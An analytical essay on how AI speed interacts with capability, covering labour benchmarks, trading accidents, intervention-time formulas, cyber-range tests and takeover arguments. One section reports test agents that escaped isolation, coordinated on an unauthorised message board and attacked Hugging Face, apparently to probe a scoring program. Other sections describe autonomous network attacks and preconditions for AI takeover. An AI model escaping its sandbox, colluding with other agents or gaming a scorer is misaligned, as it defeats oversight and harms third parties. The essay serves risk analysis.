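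An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. For example, an agent might submit eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes.

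The best rate has since risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The same three models top the ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

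A rate of 15.8 per cent is 38 of 240 projects, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

Some of the improvement since 2025 came from better test conditions, not from the models themselves. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic program reviewed each draft and sent it back for changes. The spending limit also rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. This is still a fair way to find out what the models can do, since a real user could give them the same help.

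The price of an attempt also matters to a client who could hire a freelancer instead. If 15.8 per cent of Fable 5's attempts succeed regardless of the project's price, trying it first on an average project, priced at $633, saves money only if the attempt and checking the result together cost less than $100 (15.8 per cent of $633). On a $200 project, they would have to cost less than $32.

People score 100 per cent on this test by definition, because the freelancer's own version is the standard. Nobody hired other freelancers to repeat the projects, and many of them would probably have produced work that the evaluators rejected, especially since the original freelancers chose which past work to offer and reviewers then cut 550 projects to 240. The test measures how often an agent matches a professional's selected work, which is a higher standard than the work of any freelancer a client might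 hire.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the evaluators are reliable, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree about 95 per cent of the time, since both would reject nearly everything. The agreement rate will be a better test of the evaluators once agents pass more often.

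Judging this work is hard even for a capable program. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture should have been based on was crude, as anyone who opened it would notice. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to track progress but not to estimate how much of the work an employer could use.

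### Which version do experts prefer?

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals, gives much higher scores. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study. On the 220 tasks used for the main results, the experts judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

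OpenAI has since reported scores of 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The company evaluated its own models, though its original study ranked a competitor's model first.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The experts also agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. Such disagreement pulls scores towards 50 per cent, since judges who picked at random would give each side half the wins. This makes a weaker model look closer to the professionals than it is, but it can't explain a score of 83 per cent.

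Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save an expert who reviews its work. In the table, a speed of 2 means finishing in half the time. With one try, the expert does the task herself if the model's version doesn't win. With repeated tries, she keeps asking for another version until one wins.

| Model | Comparisons won | Speed without review | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
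|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the least useful. It was 327 times as fast as the experts, but its work beat theirs so rarely that using it slowed them down. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes on tasks that took people 404 minutes on average. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and when the model had only one try, experts still had to do 61 per cent of the tasks themselves, so almost all of its speed advantage disappeared.

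This calculation is strict, because it assumes the expert redoes every task on which the model's version isn't better than a professional's. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing versions and rated about 29 per cent of them bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest usable but weaker than the professional's version, or even better. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, she would redo about 18 per cent of all tasks, and one try with GPT-5 would make her about 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12. An employer who needs only adequate work therefore gains much more from the same model, except where mistakes do serious harm, since about 3 per cent of the losing versions had catastrophic faults, such as a wrong diagnosis.

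GDPval also leaves out the work of gathering information. Its instructions contain everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Why are the scores so far apart?

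GPT-5 won 39 per cent of its comparisons in GDPval but had an automation rate of only 1.7 per cent on the freelance projects. GDPval seems to be the stricter test, since the model's version had to beat the professional's to win, while a freelance project passed if it matched the freelancer's. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects include far more design, video, sound and 3D modelling, where the model has to look at or listen to its work to check it. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their agents, which wrote code for nearly everything, even to design a logo.

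Neither score measures what share of jobs programs can do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect programs to become more useful in practice as their scores on both tests rise. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that a program could do a whole profession's work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team.

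Programs also fail many tasks in newer tests. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best model listed, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 per cent of them, although its average score was 77.4 per cent. This suggests that it often did most of a task but got something wrong. The ranking includes no score for people, so it doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than they are.

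The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but these models are newer than any in the other studies, and an employer who would have to use the work is a good judge of it.

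### What does a 16-hour time horizon mean?

METR's time horizon measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which can be written as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a task takes a person and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the success rate is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

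A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take *people* 16 hours. People often mistake this figure for how long the model can work, but the model may finish the tasks much sooner. GPT-5, for example, took four and a half minutes on GDPval's tasks, which took people almost seven hours. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can stand in for an employee for two days, since few employers would keep someone who failed at half of such tasks.

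METR's horizon for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was three and a half minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours, the latest clear value in the range METR trusts. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, so if a model fails too few of the tasks, METR can give only a lower bound.

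The people whom METR times are also often new to the software they work on. An employee who knows that software well might need much less time for the same change, so a 12-hour horizon may correspond to less than 12 hours of that employee's work.

Studies differ on whether longer tasks are harder for programs. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that took people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success, if anything, rose slightly with the time a person had needed, so it decided not to calculate time horizons. The models still cannot do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recorded tune, but they can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

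Both results make sense if length predicts difficulty only within one kind of work. A long piece of code is usually harder than a short one, but a short tune may be harder for a language model than either. METR's horizons are therefore much better evidence about software than about work in general.

### How the time budget changes the winner

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compares people and programs working to the same deadline, which a time horizon doesn't do. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research, such as making code run as fast as possible on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and METR gave agents the same tasks.

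When each side had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

The agents could try out ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. An expert might spend the first two hours reading the code and produce little, then use what she had learned for the rest of the day. The agents looked better than the experts at AI research in the two-hour results but worse in the 32-hour results.

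Those agents are now two years old, and programs have improved greatly at such tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model. The company reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

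These factors measure the speed of the code, so they don't mean that Mythos Preview is 52 times as fast or as good as a person. Anthropic's estimate also stops at eight hours. The experts in RE-Bench overtook the agents only when they had a full day or more, and we don't know how far a person would get with Anthropic's code in a week. Still, 52 is so far above four that experts have probably lost the lead they had at eight hours, at least on tasks like this one.

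Programs are well suited to speeding up code because every attempt can be tested with a clock. Research questions usually have no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions.

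Two papers can't tell us how often agents fail at research. The authors had also already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. But they knew the subject better than almost anyone, and it is striking that engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's time, was not what the agents lacked. If agents can do the engineering but not yet decide what an experiment shows or which one to run next, they could save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. (How far this already speeds up AI research itself is a separate question.)

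### More code than finished software

Companies that use programs to write code produce more of it. In one study, He and colleagues (2026) counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to review, and found 2.09 times as many as at baseline. But a pull request isn't yet a finished product. It can be large or small, and somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

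According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent. The number of releases, the versions developers make available to users, rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks could explain why coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent but releases rose by 30 per cent. If coding were about 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and everything else took as long as before, then coding 2.8 times as fast would produce 30 per cent more releases. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and testing them. The developers may also have written more code than they needed, or put more changes into each release. Because 180 per cent is the largest increase in coding activity, comparing it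 with the figure for releases may make the gap look wider than it usually is.

GDPval shows a similar loss between the draft and the finished work, with GPT-5's speed advantage falling from 90 times to 1.39 times once an expert has to review and retry. The agreement between the two studies carries some weight because their methods are very different. GDPval's figures are calculated from test results, while the other study recorded what developers did. Together they support the claim that programs produce a first version far faster than people do, but give much less support to the claim that people with these programs finish far more work.

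More recent models should narrow this gap, because a program that is right more often needs fewer retries and perhaps less review. The downloads are harder to explain by errors or slow checking. Users have limited time for new software, and a developer can't raise demand by 30 per cent just by releasing 30 per cent more.

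## Is speed the kind of capability that makes software dangerous?

In most companies, people review a program's drafts and approve its changes before anyone uses them. This review slows the program down but lets people catch mistakes before they do harm. Speed should therefore be most dangerous where programs act without waiting for review.

One objection is that speed is harmless without breadth, goals or access, since most fast programs are not a threat. Pocket calculators have been far faster than people at arithmetic for half a century, and the chess program Stockfish runs on laptops all over the world. Each does only one kind of thing, and neither has access to anything valuable, since Stockfish can only propose chess moves. A calculator also has no goals. MIRI uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour, because it keeps playing to win and changes its plan when something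 gets in the way, but its goal concerns nothing outside the chessboard.

This is true of programs that lack all three. Lacking one is not enough, so companies can't make every fast program safe by keeping it narrow. In well-documented cases, very narrow programs that only followed simple rules have done great damage in financial markets because they had access to them.

### Two accidents in the financial markets

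On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, found the fault in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never retested the old function.

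In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on the eight servers that ran the program, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the switch turned on the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. The old function no longer stopped when it should have, and Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

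Knight made about 1,500 trades a second and lost an average of about $115 on each. A clerk making the same mistake by hand once a minute would have lost about $5,000 in the same 45 minutes, and probably less, because Knight's volume of trading moved some prices against it. The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Speed played a less simple part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a study of the trading records, quotes the official report. That afternoon a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program was set to target sales of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when other traders became busier,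 even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

According to the official report on the flash crash, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini fell by 5.1 per cent in just over 13 minutes. The panic spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the big E-mini sale began.

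Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. Buyers were also scarce. According to official figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010), investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts during the 13 minutes, while those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000. The fund's instruction to ignore the price was a design mistake unrelated to speed, since a program that stopped selling when the price dropped could have been just as fast. Speed alone would not have caused this crash, but it left people very little time to correct the other mistakes.

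### How much happens before anyone can intervene?

If a program takes r actions a second and people need T seconds to stop it, then the number of actions it takes before they intervene is

N = r × T.

At 100 actions a second, a program can complete 90,000 actions (N) within a response time of 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. A person who took one action a minute would complete 15.

The response time includes noticing a problem, finding its cause and stopping it. Knight had trouble with all three. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which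 turned on the faulty function there as well. So a quick response can make things worse if people act before they understand the problem.

A simple automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but trading continued after the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, the account passed its limit in less than a second. If a program had cut the connection five seconds after the trouble began, Knight would have made about 7,400 unwanted trades and lost less than $1 million at the average rate. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind, and Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under that rule (SEC, 2013).

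A brake of this sort ended the fall of the E-mini in 2010. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software detected that prices were about to cascade and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, though hardly enough for a person to pick up a telephone. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures markets, called for more such "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

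Kirilenko and colleagues explain why a short pause can help. While trading continues, a program gains by acting before the others, so everyone rushes to sell. During a pause nobody can act first, and if the market reopens with an auction that handles all the orders together, buyers have time to come in. People write the pause rule in advance, and a program applies it faster than they could.

Such brakes have limits. The 2010 pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it. A brake also needs a warning sign that a computer can measure, such as a sudden fall in price. No simple rule can identify a foolish clause in a contract or a piece of code that will fail next month.

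### A year of thought in a week

The trading programs were fast but simple. A better-known argument about speed concerns minds that are as capable as ours but run much faster. Bostrom calls this speed superintelligence. At 50 times human speed, such a mind would do a year of human thinking in about a week.

MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and regards this as the least we should expect of superintelligence. Each week would give them about 190 years of thinking time. MIRI concludes that they would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week and would defeat us as easily as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

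The argument is weakest where it assumes that faster thinking brings proportionally faster progress. Suppose a project needs a year of thought followed by a year of experiments. If the scientists think at 50 times human speed, the project takes a year and a week. At 10,000 times human speed, it takes a year and 53 minutes, so thinking another 200 times as fast saves only a week.

MIRI accepts that tests would slow such a civilisation down, but argues that fast thinkers would find ways to need fewer of them. Software developers try several designs a day because they can. Space probe designers plan carefully and run simulations because a failed launch is expensive. To people thinking 10,000 times as fast as we do, a one-day test would seem to last 27 years, so they would plan each test as carefully as a launch. MIRI also expects them to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can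 run experiments and build things faster than human-sized equipment.

This is a good reply, but the space probe example also shows its limits. Engineers can simulate a flight to Jupiter because people have spent centuries observing how planets and falling objects move. A simulation can't reveal a fact about the world that doesn't follow from what its makers put into it. So the number of experiments that careful thought can replace depends on the field and on how well researchers design the experiments. In the example above, scientists who needed only five weeks of experiments would save far more time than scientists who merely thought 200 times as fast.

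Running experiments side by side can also speed up research without making the chemistry any faster. The essay in Asia Times quotes an account of a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo. The model proposed experiments, received the results and chose what to try next, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40 per cent. One commentator estimated that a researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month. The system tested 6,000 in each round, which would take a researcher 17 to 25 years at that pace.

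This doesn't work when each experiment depends on the result of the one before it. A chip factory also takes years to build, and a court or regulator may take just as long to decide a case, although people can hurry institutions when they think the matter is urgent enough. Two hundred years of progress a week is therefore much too high an estimate for most of science. But even with these limits, fast thinkers might make progress much faster than we do now.

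### Breaking into a computer network

Speed should be especially useful for attacking a computer network, because such an attack involves little waiting for physical processes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, the attacker must steal data from a protected database on a company network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

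In April 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole chain. The table shows the results since then on this network and two harder ones. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December, simulates a company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
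|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the later version of Mythos Preview would do this much better nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth attempt, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra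 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

These improvements came mainly from skill. AISI plots progress against the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so producing tokens faster doesn't improve a model's results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that newer models complete more of the attack with the same number of tokens. Even with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average in AISI's April results, against 22 for Mythos Preview.

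On Zero Energy, the two successful models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, were equally reliable despite their different speeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives their median times as 42.6 and 15.4 hours, respectively. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Faster chips would not have given GPT-5.6 Sol these abilities.

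Speed matters more when someone is defending the network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for an attack. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" the defenders. A 15.4-hour attack that begins when the staff go home at 5 p.m. ends at about 8:24 the next morning. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so starting at the same time it would have finished before midnight. A company that checks its alerts the next morning would be too late, but one that notices a suspicious machine and disconnects it within an hour could stop either attack.

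The newer models may not be much better at avoiding notice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's average success at finding and exploiting weaknesses was 100 per cent, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its success at evasion was 52 per cent, against 51. Irregular also found that the model failed against fully hardened targets. That failure is consistent with AISI's results, because Zero Energy was easier than the word "hardened" suggests. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start.

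The low price of an attack may matter more than its speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so a thousand attacks would cost about $168,000, and they could all run at once. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs needs only a few of a thousand attacks to succeed.

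Repeated attempts on one network help less than the test results suggest. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and failure has no consequences, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also has a 30 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, the chance of ever getting in is at most 50 per cent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

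These tests used models without the safeguards that companies add before release, so an ordinary customer can't simply order such an attack. The same official expects models with similar abilities to become available for anyone to download during 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his advice to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, which would make T smaller.

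### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concludes that AI agents probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in what it thought was an isolated environment. OpenAI says that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

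METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

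The agents needed skill to get in at all, and their numbers then gave them a lot of working time. If all 700 had worked for the full three days, they would have put in about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. They also shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

Speed mainly made the agents hard to supervise. A person who spent a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need 29 working weeks, so nobody could have read the whole conversation as it happened. But OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. With a response time that long, much slower agents could have done the same damage. The agents also could not have reached Hugging Face at any speed if the isolation had worked.

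### Does AI speed up AI research?

Speed would be more worrying if it compounded. AI already helps write the software for new AI, and MIRI warns that this can become a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

Such a loop speeds up or dies out depending on how quickly the research becomes harder. Suppose each generation of AI makes research s times as fast, but the next improvement takes d times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes d/s times as long to develop as the one before. If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the ratio is 0.8 and progress speeds up. If d is 1.8, the ratio is 1.2 and progress slows down, even though AI speeds up the research every time.

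In the first case, if the first generation takes 12 months, ten generations would take about 54 months, compared with 120 if every generation took a year. The next ten would take less than six months, and under the formula any number of generations could fit within five years of the start. This is the "intelligence explosion" that I.J. Good predicted.

Suppose that three months of each generation can't be shortened, perhaps because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. The first ten generations then take about 70 months and the next ten about 34. AI still improves much faster than it would without the feedback, but there is no explosion because every generation takes at least three months.

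The evidence so far suggests that AI helps with parts of AI research but has not caused an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's models have become very good at speeding up training code, and METR guesses that AI is behind most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, though a smaller gain is still possible. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast and the gain stayed at that level, progress would be faster but would not compound. To show that the gains are compounding, researchers would need to find that each generation of AI takes less time to develop than the one before, and that the companies' growing spending on chips and staff doesn't explain the difference.

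### What would a takeover require?

Noah Smith doesn't think AI would have to surpass people at everything to take control of the planet, but he doesn't think speed would be enough either. In the essay that Asia Times republished, he bets that today's AI could defeat humanity if it had three things:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory
- highly capable robots
- automation of the whole chain of production that AI depends on

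An agent that forgets what it was doing can't carry out a plan that lasts for years, however quickly it thinks. Without robots, it needs people to do its physical work. An AI that got rid of people before it could make its own chips and electricity would stop working when the chips wore out or the power failed. Smith admits that he may be wrong about today's AI, but he doubts that he will still be wrong in three or four years.

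Smith suggests restricting at least one of the three if we don't want to hand over control. This doesn't follow from his bet, because even if the three together are enough for a takeover, two of them may be enough as well. Restricting robots would protect us only if AI needed robots to take over. MIRI expects a superintelligence to use engineered microbes or very small machines, and an AI might also pay or persuade people to work for it. Even so, Smith's restrictions would probably make a takeover harder, and governments could inspect robot factories more easily than they could measure a program's intelligence.

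A program can also do serious harm without taking over anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no robots or chip factories. Smith's list is therefore a poor test of whether a program is safe, even if he is right about what a takeover would require.

### Danger in itself or multiplier?

The formula for intervention can be extended to include harm. If each action does an average harm h, the total before anyone intervenes is

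H = r × T × h.

Stockfish does no harm when it proposes a move, so the total harm stays at zero no matter how fast the program runs. Knight Capital's average loss per trade was small, but its software traded at an enormous rate. If a program can break into a company's network, a single success may be a disaster, even if it takes two days. The harm per action depends largely on what Narayanan and Kapoor call power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and speed multiplies that harm.

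OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In September OpenAI put Astra at this level. The definition doesn't mention speed, so a model that took a month over each attack would still meet it.

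Speed creates a danger of its own when the safeguard is a person stepping in. Suppose a bank lets a program make payments, and a clerk needs an hour to notice and stop a series of fraudulent ones. If the program takes a day to empty an account, the clerk can save about 96 per cent of the money. If it takes a minute, the clerk saves nothing. The faster program has no new skill, goal or access, but the bank has lost its protection. Limiting how much the program can pay out in an hour would restore that protection, though it would also delay some legitimate payments.
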